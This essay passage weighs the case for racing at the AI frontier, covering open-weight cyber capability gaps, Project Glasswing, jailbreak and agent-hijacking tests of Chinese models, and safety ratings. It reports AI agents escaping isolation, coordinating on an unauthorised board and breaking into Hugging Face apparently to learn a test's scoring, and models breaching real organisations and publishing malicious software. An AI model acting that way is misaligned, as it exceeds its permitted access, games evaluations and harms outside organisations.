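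The gap seems to be wider for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British institute AISI, puts it at four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6, which is four months older. In simulated company networks, where a model must carry an attack through many steps, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence, because it has fewer such tests and cannot tell whether a model stops for lack of hacking skill or persistence. The networks also had no active defenders.

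Later results for GLM-5.3 depend on who ran the test. Z.ai reported that the model outperformed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Epoch AI, using its index of cyber skills, placed it six to seven months behind in October. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model but still short of the leaders (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

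In November the testing company Vals reported a smaller difference. An open DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, against 81 per cent for a restricted OpenAI model. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where DeepSeek achieved 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's model achieved 27. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays the results from WIRED, adds that an attempt cost two or three dollars with DeepSeek and 17 to 46 dollars with OpenAI's model. Together these estimates suggest that a dangerous ability stays exclusive for three to seven months. Whether that time is shrinking depends on the measure. AISI's gap on cyber tasks was six to ten months in 2025 and has since fallen, while Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from three months to four.

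### Why nobody can recall a release

A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use the model, block dangerous requests, ban customers, repair safeguards that someone has bypassed and, in the worst case, withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently removes all these options. The published model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. Copies also circulate on private computers that no one can monitor. A developer can test its model before publication, as Z.ai did, but it can't undo the decision to publish.

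Open weights also help defenders. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's security staff sent records of the attack to commercial models for analysis. The providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, blocked the requests. The staff then used their own copy of the open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to a statement quoted by the programmer Willison. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes him alongside a critic, Papadatos, who replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

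### Two opposite conclusions

Supporters of the worse-hands argument conclude that a careful developer must have each dangerous ability first, because criminals and hostile governments will have it within months. Critics conclude from the same facts that a leading developer can only delay access, not prevent it, and that its own models shorten the delay if rivals train on their answers.

Having an ability first is different from getting it sooner. The head start is the number of months between the day a careful developer gives defenders an ability and the day an open-weight model gives it to everyone. If no careful developer builds the model, defenders and attackers get the ability on the same day and there is no head start, which is a good argument for taking part at the frontier.

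The leaders' head start over open-weight developers, *H*, is a poor argument for full speed. If the leaders reach an ability three months sooner and open-weight developers follow after the usual delay, the open-weight version also arrives three months sooner. *H* stays the same, and defenders must cope with each new ability earlier. Full speed lengthens *H* only if the followers cannot keep pace.

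Slowing down can also shorten defenders' head start. As with the lead over China, a delay of *S* months shortens it by *S*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of the delay that also affects followers. With a six-month head start, a three-month delay and *r* = 0.5, defenders would have 4.5 months instead of six. But attackers would also get the ability 1.5 months later, which gives defenders longer to repair their software with the weaker models they already have.

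A leader can also lengthen *H* by not selling its most dangerous model, since rivals then have much less to copy. Anthropic tried this in April 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, though Anthropic did not train it for hacking. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that the skill emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. The model solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. It was also the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

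Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would not release the model generally. It gave access through Project Glasswing to twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and about 150 joined in June. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic's terms excluded companies controlled from China or Russia.

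Anthropic wrote at the launch that abilities like those of Mythos would spread before long. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, estimated in June that open models were perhaps five to seven months behind and could soon match Mythos. On that estimate, counting from April, they would catch up some time between September and November.

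### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported more than 10,000 serious software flaws found in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and better techniques for steering them, so some of the improvement was available to people without Mythos. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. The independent tests contradict him on hacking skill in general, but they do not show how much Glasswing's results depended on the model.

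Repairing the flaws proved much harder. Anthropic described verifying, reporting and patching as the new bottleneck, and some open-source maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly. Counts of repaired flaws vary widely. The table compares Anthropic's May update with Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

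| Published | What the count covers | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects | 530 | 75 |
| October 2026 | All flaws from 33 organisations and Anthropic's own scanning | About 135,000 | Over 9,300 |
| 9 November 2026 | All findings in Anthropic's public record | 37,966 | 217 |
| 30 November 2026 | Flaws in 680 open-source projects | 5,087 | 629 |

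VulnCheck, a security company, uses the third row to argue that the project overwhelmed maintainers for little benefit. It also notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being real vulnerabilities. Anthropic's rate in May was much better, with reviewers confirming about 91 per cent of the 1,752 findings they checked. The public record probably understates the repairs, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But even by the most favourable count, in May, defenders had repaired only about one flaw in seven.

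Mosk has the best evidence on large companies. He used public records of disclosed flaws to compare 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese technology firms before and after the launch. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 36 a month each relative to the Chinese firms, from a base of 29. Their own security teams went from finding about four flaws a month to finding 32. The firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

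The extra disclosures did not visibly help attackers either. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 per cent. This does not show that Glasswing reduced attacks, because the number of exploited flaws did not change, and doubling the disclosures would by itself halve the share. Mosk also measured when companies published fixes, not when users installed them.

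Anthropic chose the Glasswing participants, and Chinese firms differ from them in size and disclosure rules, so part of the difference may have other causes. The increase in disclosures was only about 40 per cent when compared with 26 large firms outside China, according to Mediafax. But independent researchers, who are paid for the flaws they report, may have spread the benefit to other companies. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

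### When a comparable open model arrived

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after the Glasswing launch. Whether the model matches Mythos Preview is in dispute. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks GLM-5.3 crossed the same threshold "by all measures". Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months, which would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the best models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. If so, the head start continued into the autumn.

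In October, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn browser security fixes into attacks. Browser makers often publish the code of a fix before the update reaches users, and attackers can study it to learn about the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacker could read files on a user's computer once the user visited a web page. According to a Russian news report on the experiment, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the model needed 12 to 48 hours for each attack. The researchers told Mozilla, which closed a crucial gap on 27 October. They spent about $100,000 trying the same with Google's Chrome and failed.

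Both browser makers had used Mythos, so a head start did not guarantee safety. In November OpenAI's researchers found another 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox with GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI, like Anthropic, released first to vetted defenders (CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). A stronger model finds flaws that earlier models missed, so defenders need another head start each time one is released.

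The damage so far is hard to judge. In early autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had been openly released in April. He revisited the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a run of critical disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". He still expects society to muddle through, but doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and turbulent adjustment. The disclosures are weak evidence of harm, since successful defenders would also produce them. In August, however, Axios reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

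### What "keeping it out" can mean

Whoever leads in AI can no longer promise to keep hacking ability from criminals, only to delay it by perhaps three to seven months. The value of that delay depends on how well defenders use it. Large companies can use a few months well because they own their code and employ people to repair it. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for business customers, those customers patched over 2,100 flaws with an ordinary public model. Volunteers who maintain open-source software cannot handle reports at that rate, and hospitals may take a long time to install the fixes.

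The delay helps less against dangers other than cyberattacks. Software makers can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but protecting people against a new pathogen would take vaccines, stockpiles and trained staff. People living under a repressive government have no equivalent of a patch, so a few months' delay only postpones the harm unless someone uses the time to change what the government can buy or do.

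The spread of open weights supports part of the worse-hands argument, because it gives a careful developer a reason to be first and to share its model with defenders before anyone else can use it. But it doesn't justify hurrying to the next model while most of the flaws the last one found are still unfixed. In January 2027, Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days, from the 90 days in its May 2026 policy. Maintainers will then have less time to write each fix, though some had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

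## Whether rivals are less careful than the leaders

Delaying the spread of a dangerous model matters more if the companies that build it later would handle it carelessly. This is premise 3 applied to other developers. A careless developer can let criminals use its models for attacks or weapons (misuse), or train and run models that it cannot reliably direct (loss of control). Misuse is much easier to study from outside, since anyone with access to a model can send it dangerous requests and count the refusals. But refusal rates are a poor guide to loss of control, because a model that always refuses to help build a bomb may still break into a computer that nobody asked it to attack.

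### Refusal tests of Chinese models

Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Cisco, which sells network security products, published a test of the model's safeguards. They tried 50 common jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and R1 blocked none of them. Other leading models showed at least partial resistance, according to Fortune (2025).

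The US government's CAISI ran its own comparison that September, using three DeepSeek models and four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the most secure of the three, an updated R1 called R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

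TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, so the test left out any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service. The same article says American models complied with 5 to 12 per cent of the harmful requests. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight. If that range includes gpt-oss, a company can publish a model's weights and still train it to resist common jailbreaks.

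An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models did. Anthropic's *2028* paper cites the result as a sign that the pattern at DeepSeek has continued. Anthropic did not run the test, but it had an interest in choosing unflattering evidence about a competitor.

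Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in July. CAISI sent it 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, first unaltered and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks diverted it from its task. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working software exploit step by step, with no stated bad intention. It also answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 come from different companies, so comparing the two evaluations does not show whether either company improved. It does show that a Chinese developer can now train a model that resists the tricks that worked on DeepSeek's.

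In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI tested the American models with their makers' filters in place and the Chinese models as bare weights. This is a fair comparison of what a criminal can get, because criminals can download the weights too, but a less fair measure of how much care a company takes with its own customers. Since users of an open-weight model can remove its refusals, publishing the weights matters more for misuse than the refusal rate does, and Meta and OpenAI have also published weights.

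UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations. They switched off the filters around the American models in the test to measure those models' full ability, so the results do not compare how often Kimi and the American models refuse. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, in October that Moonshot was now curbing Kimi's help with cyber offence.

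Most of this evidence comes from a security vendor, the US government and a commercial rival, so a similar finding from a Chinese state-affiliated body is important. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and found most of them weak against cyber misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

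The record also has gaps that are not the fault of Chinese companies. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results sat unused for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. The British institute published evaluations of only American systems until 2026. Outsiders therefore know much less about how Chinese models behaved in 2024 and early 2025 than about how American ones did.

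### What Chinese developers have changed

According to Anthropic's *2028*, in 2025 only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Developers may test more than they publish, but outsiders cannot check unpublished tests.

In December 2024, a group of Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up through CAICT. Two months later, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a summit in Paris, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The association reissued the commitments in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not join this second round. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none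 of the Chinese companies that made safety promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024 had kept them, and that compliance was also patchy elsewhere.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further at the 2025 conference. With Concordia AI, it published a framework for managing frontier risks and the results of its own risk tests, which drew on international practice. But the framework does not bind DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, whose models come closer to the American frontier than the laboratory's do.

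DeepSeek has become a little more open. The version of its R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025 included the company's own safety tests. DeepSeek rated the model without added safeguards as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. CAISI published its much harsher result the same month, which is a reason to check who ran a test before comparing scores. Concordia AI's briefing of mid-October 2026 covers DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, where an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. That work is more relevant to loss of control than any refusal test. The briefing also reports that ByteDance has set up a new safety department.

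Chinese safety tests have mostly focused on content and legal compliance rather than frontier risks. By the end of 2024, Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* listed more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed institutions had published tests for frontier risks. But the official registration process mainly checked a model's content and whether it discriminated. CAICT found that foreign evaluations concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. It ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, though it recommended long-term monitoring. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the use of AI in biological attacks, so official attention to frontier risks may be catching up. CAICT has also started a new round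 of assessments that Chinese companies can register for (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

Concordia AI published the 2026 edition of its survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, in July. It also runs a platform that independently evaluates frontier models. In May the platform's results showed that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, as several models crossed a key threshold. It had updated the platform less than a month earlier, so a change in method may explain part of the rise.

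### How independent graders rate the leaders

The broadest comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Seven experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, graded nine companies in six areas. Grades run from A, worth 4 points, to F, worth 0.

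In the table, "current harms" covers safety test scores, protection against tampering, privacy, incident handling and military use. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling much stronger AI, so it is the one of the six areas most closely related to loss of control.

| Developer | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score | Current harms | Existential safety |
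|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral (France) | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The three highest-rated companies are American and well ahead of every Chinese company. Below them, a company's nationality doesn't predict its rating well. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher overall than xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) and did better than Meta on current harms. None of the three Chinese companies has published a full safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to China's regulations rather than to the companies' own leadership. But a company that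 is careful because the law requires it protects people as well as one that is careful by choice, as long as the law covers the right danger.

The American companies had different strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic led five of the six areas, helped by a fairly detailed safety framework, tests for whether models scheme against their developers, and a commitment to outside audits. OpenAI had the broadest risk assessment and the most varied outside testing, but its leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, but the panel could not tell which body there could stop a release without top executives' approval. Meta had a more detailed framework than before and paid outsiders to find flaws that could contribute to catastrophes, but it was enforcing an agreement that kept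 a critic from disparaging it. The panel found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or a procedure linking failed safety tests to release decisions.

The grades depend on the judgement of the reviewers, who each decided how to weigh the evidence. Some indicators reward companies for answering the institute's survey or endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, neither of which has much to do with how they build models. Small changes in grade also mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score was only 0.02 short of a C+.

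A second grading looked only at written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A young industry might be expected to score badly against standards that took others decades to develop. The paper found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" throughout the industry, with companies typically describing open research questions instead of safeguards.

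*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found it often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and named only Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, as having committed to outside checks. Anthropic comes first in both gradings, which gives independent support to its claim to be more careful than its rivals. But the best grade any company received for loss of control was D+, and the panel called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate".

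### The incidents of 2026

The panel stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. In the following weeks, several of the highest-rated companies disclosed that their models had attacked outside organisations.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked rather than stealing the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible,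 according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

Ten days after that discovery, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Meta and Google have disclosed breaches as well.

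Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called the Hugging Face attack by far the most severe of these, but thought it would be a mistake to treat it as one company's failure. He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. He also feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though he gives no calculation for this.

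The change is partly due to more capable models. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own for long, so a badly configured test would probably have harmed nobody. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. The same mistake now has much worse consequences.

This doesn't excuse the companies, however. They were testing these models for hacking ability, so they had good reason to expect that the models might hack something. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, and OpenAI's agents were not properly isolated. These are ordinary security errors, and the companies could have prevented them without any breakthrough in controlling AI. The Future of Life Institute's panel had already advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before adopting them widely. That advice concerned everyday use inside the company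 more than tests, but in both cases a model can do harm before release. Even if companies are no more careless than in 2023, their precautions have not kept up with what their models can do.

More disclosure probably also explains some of the rise in reported incidents, though this is hard to measure. Anthropic's disclosure covered tests from earlier months, and OpenAI let outside investigators examine what its agents had done. In OpenAI's case the victim spoke first, so the company's openness doesn't deserve all the credit. Companies that look for such incidents and report them will appear to have more of them, so a count of incidents can't be used to rank developers. The cases described here all involve American companies. A Chinese developer that publishes no safety evaluations would be unlikely to publish its accidents, but Chinese companies also had less capable models over these months,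 and so fewer opportunities to cause an accident of this kind.

The companies with the best safety grades were therefore the ones whose models did the damage. Good grades reflect better testing and more openness, but the same companies run the most capable agents. A careless company with a weaker model may be less dangerous at any given moment than a careful one with a stronger model. A developer that cites careless rivals as its reason for leading should compare itself with them at the same level of capability, and nobody has yet been able to observe Chinese developers at the level of Mythos 5.

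### The race to the top

Premise 4 requires the leader to reduce the harm, and Amodei's account of how it does so is the "race to the top", which he explains most fully in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He describes a company proving that careful methods are workable so that the market pushes other companies to adopt them, rather than trying to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one. Competitors can use the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and job candidates who prefer a responsible employer put pressure on other companies. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

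The spread of safety frameworks fits this account. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and by 2025 there were the 12 that Stelling and colleagues graded. The use of embedded evaluators, outside experts with ongoing, employee-like access who check whether a company follows its own safety commitments, seems to be spreading in the same way. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September 2026 without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026), and that month's White House accord with the largest AI companies recommended similar steps. By November Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. OpenAI took months to follow Anthropic's framework in 2023 but only days to promise to match it on evaluators,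 although promising them access is far short of providing it.

Governments may deserve some of the credit that Amodei gives to Anthropic's example. Most of the 12 companies published a framework only after the 2024 Seoul summit, where governments obtained promises from developers, and several updated theirs in 2026 as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached. OpenAI's quick response in 2023 is harder to explain this way, because no law then required a framework. Anthropic's example probably mattered most at first, with government pressure becoming more important later.

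The habit of having a framework spread much more than the contents did. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice that any of its peers already had. That is three times the median of 18 per cent. All these practices were public, and at least one competitor had judged each of them feasible. If the race to the top worked as strongly as Amodei believes, more companies should have copied them. The gap was widest in governance, which includes who can overrule a decision and who audits it. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like a chief risk officer's, and seven of the 12 companies scored nothing for internal audit.

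Grades have not risen across the industry either. Between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published in December, and the July 2026 edition, one of the eight companies graded in both improved, three kept the same grade and four fell. The panel had added indicators on incidents and military use, which may have lowered some grades. In the area closest to loss of control, Anthropic and OpenAI rose from D to D+, while Google DeepMind stayed at D. That is a very small improvement for half a year in which models became capable of attacking companies by themselves.

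Companies can also copy each other in weakening safety commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their promises to halt if their models become too dangerous, and some now make such a halt depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a durable alternative. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models. If each company may accept any risk that others already impose, one company's lower standard allows the rest to lower theirs. A respected company may do more harm by lowering its standard than a careless one would, because its example is harder to dismiss.

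Competition has also sped up the field. Amodei writes that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly. He says the company has at times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, as when it delayed releasing the first Claude. Since then, Anthropic's models have become some of the strongest on the market, and Chinese companies have trained on their answers. Training on Claude's programming answers makes a rival's model better at programming whether or not the rival also adopts Anthropic's safety tests.

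Nobody has measured how much sooner today's models arrived because of Anthropic, but Amodei's reasoning implies that the lost time matters. He argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well. He would answer that the time lost before 2026 mattered little. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. This answer is reasonable for research on control, but less convincing for other uses of the time, such as passing laws, repairing software and securing model weights, which did not require studying a strong model first.

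Anthropic has probably made its competitors somewhat safer, since graders credit it with practices that some others have adopted, but it has probably also made AI arrive sooner. It is uncertain which effect matters more. Amodei thinks the company's record supports its strategy overall, but he is judging his own company and doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

### Premises 3 and 4 at the end of 2026

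For misuse, the evidence supports premise 3 well in the case of DeepSeek and Moonshot. Their models helped with dangerous requests far more often than American ones did, and CAICT's findings make it hard to dismiss the pattern as American propaganda. The support is weaker for Z.ai. Its model resisted common jailbreaks, and the company held back GLM-5.3's weights while it tested the model for safety. That staged release looks like a smaller version of what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If Z.ai was following Anthropic's example, a leader's good practices can reach China, which would support premise 4.

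The evidence on loss of control does not show that the leaders are safe enough to justify overtaking a rival. American companies do more research on the problem and let more outsiders check their work, so they are probably better placed to notice when something goes wrong. But their best grade is a D+, and their models have attacked real organisations.

How much better the leader must be depends on the comparison of harms described earlier. In its starting case, a slowdown cuts the developer's own expected harm from 20 to 18 and raises the rival's chance of coming first from 10 to 20 per cent. Slowing is then the better choice when

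0.8 × 2 > 0.1 × (*R* − 20),

which means when *R*, the expected harm if the rival is first, is below 36. Racing is justified only if a rival's victory would be at least 1.8 times as harmful as the developer's own. School grades do not convert into expected harm, so the index cannot settle whether DeepSeek or xAI passes that mark. But a developer that wants to race because its rivals are careless has to claim a difference of that size. The difference also has to concern the models each would build at the same level, because a rival six months behind has weaker models for now.

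The argument that rivals are less careful is weakest among the companies competing for first place. Only 0.65 points separate Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the index. All three have disclosed breaches by their models, so none of them can easily claim that the public would be much safer if it beat the other two. The gap to xAI is larger, at 2 points, and slightly exceeds Anthropic's gap to Z.ai. An American developer worried about careless companies therefore has at least as much reason to worry about xAI, which American law could reach, as about Z.ai.

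Premise 4 has more support than in 2023, when hardly any frameworks existed for others to copy. Competitors have since followed Anthropic's example, at least in form. But the influence Amodei describes does not depend on building at full speed. He notes that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Two of the practices that spread, publishing a framework and giving evaluators access, did not require a faster model.

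## Whether a Chinese government lead would be worse than an American one

The political case for an American lead is that the Chinese Communist Party would do more harm with the strongest AI than the United States government would. This case would still stand if Chinese companies became as careful as Anthropic, because it concerns the government those companies answer to. It needs evidence about both governments, but most people who make it discuss only China's.

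### The case against Beijing

Anthropic's *2028* ranks a Party lead in AI among the greatest threats to a good outcome. Anthropic expects AI to make repression possible with few human enforcers. It also expects AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and advanced materials, so a lead in models could become a lead in most military technology. The country that builds a new ability first can also use it first. If a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview before Anthropic did, the Party would have had the first chance to use its hacking skills against American infrastructure.

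Amodei warns more bluntly that Chinese projects, even if they kept control of their AI, would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes this warning and disputes it.

The table separates the parts of this case that are about the present from those that are predictions. Both columns come from Anthropic.

| Area | Described as happening now | Predicted |
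|---|---|---|
| Repression in China | Censorship by AI; facial recognition, biometric records and monitored communications in Xinjiang, home of the Uyghur minority | Cheaper, more pervasive surveillance that needs few human enforcers |
| Armed forces | The army buys commercial AI, and uses DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks | New targeting or swarm abilities in the field within weeks |
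| Hacking | AI-assisted break-ins at companies and government agencies | Deeper access to critical systems in most countries |
| Exports | Surveillance tools that help other autocrats stifle dissent | Stronger repression worldwide if China sets the frontier |

Anthropic is also an interested party here, but its statement that the surveillance in Xinjiang is extensively documented is well supported. Its claim about DeepSeek models is evidence of what the army uses, but not of how well the swarms work. The predictions assume the Chinese government will behave the same way with stronger models, which is reasonable because it has embraced each earlier surveillance technology. Deploying a new ability within weeks is plausible for a hacking tool, but much less so for drones, which have to be manufactured.

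An American lead would do little about the best-documented harm, the Party's repression of its own citizens. China built the surveillance system in Xinjiang years before today's chatbots existed, and facial recognition does not require a frontier model. If American companies stay seven months ahead, the Party still gets each new ability seven months later and can then use it on its citizens. Most repression inside China therefore counts towards both *D* and *R*, because it would happen whoever leads. A lead can mainly affect what the Party does to other countries, and whose products and rules spread abroad.

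Some advocates also think AI models would carry the politics of their makers. Clark (2025) told Congress that AI from authoritarian nations would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its builders personally wanted. Chinese chatbots do avoid subjects the Party censors. But Claude, an American model, was used to help build a Chinese police system, so at least for surveillance, who uses a model seems to matter more than who built it.

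### What Beijing seems to want

The case for racing assumes that Beijing is trying to build general AI before the United States does. Anthropic says the Chinese Communist Party is "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power and has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Chinese companies are certainly trying to reach the frontier, but the government may not share their ambitions. It would also subsidise chips if it only wanted to stop depending on American suppliers.

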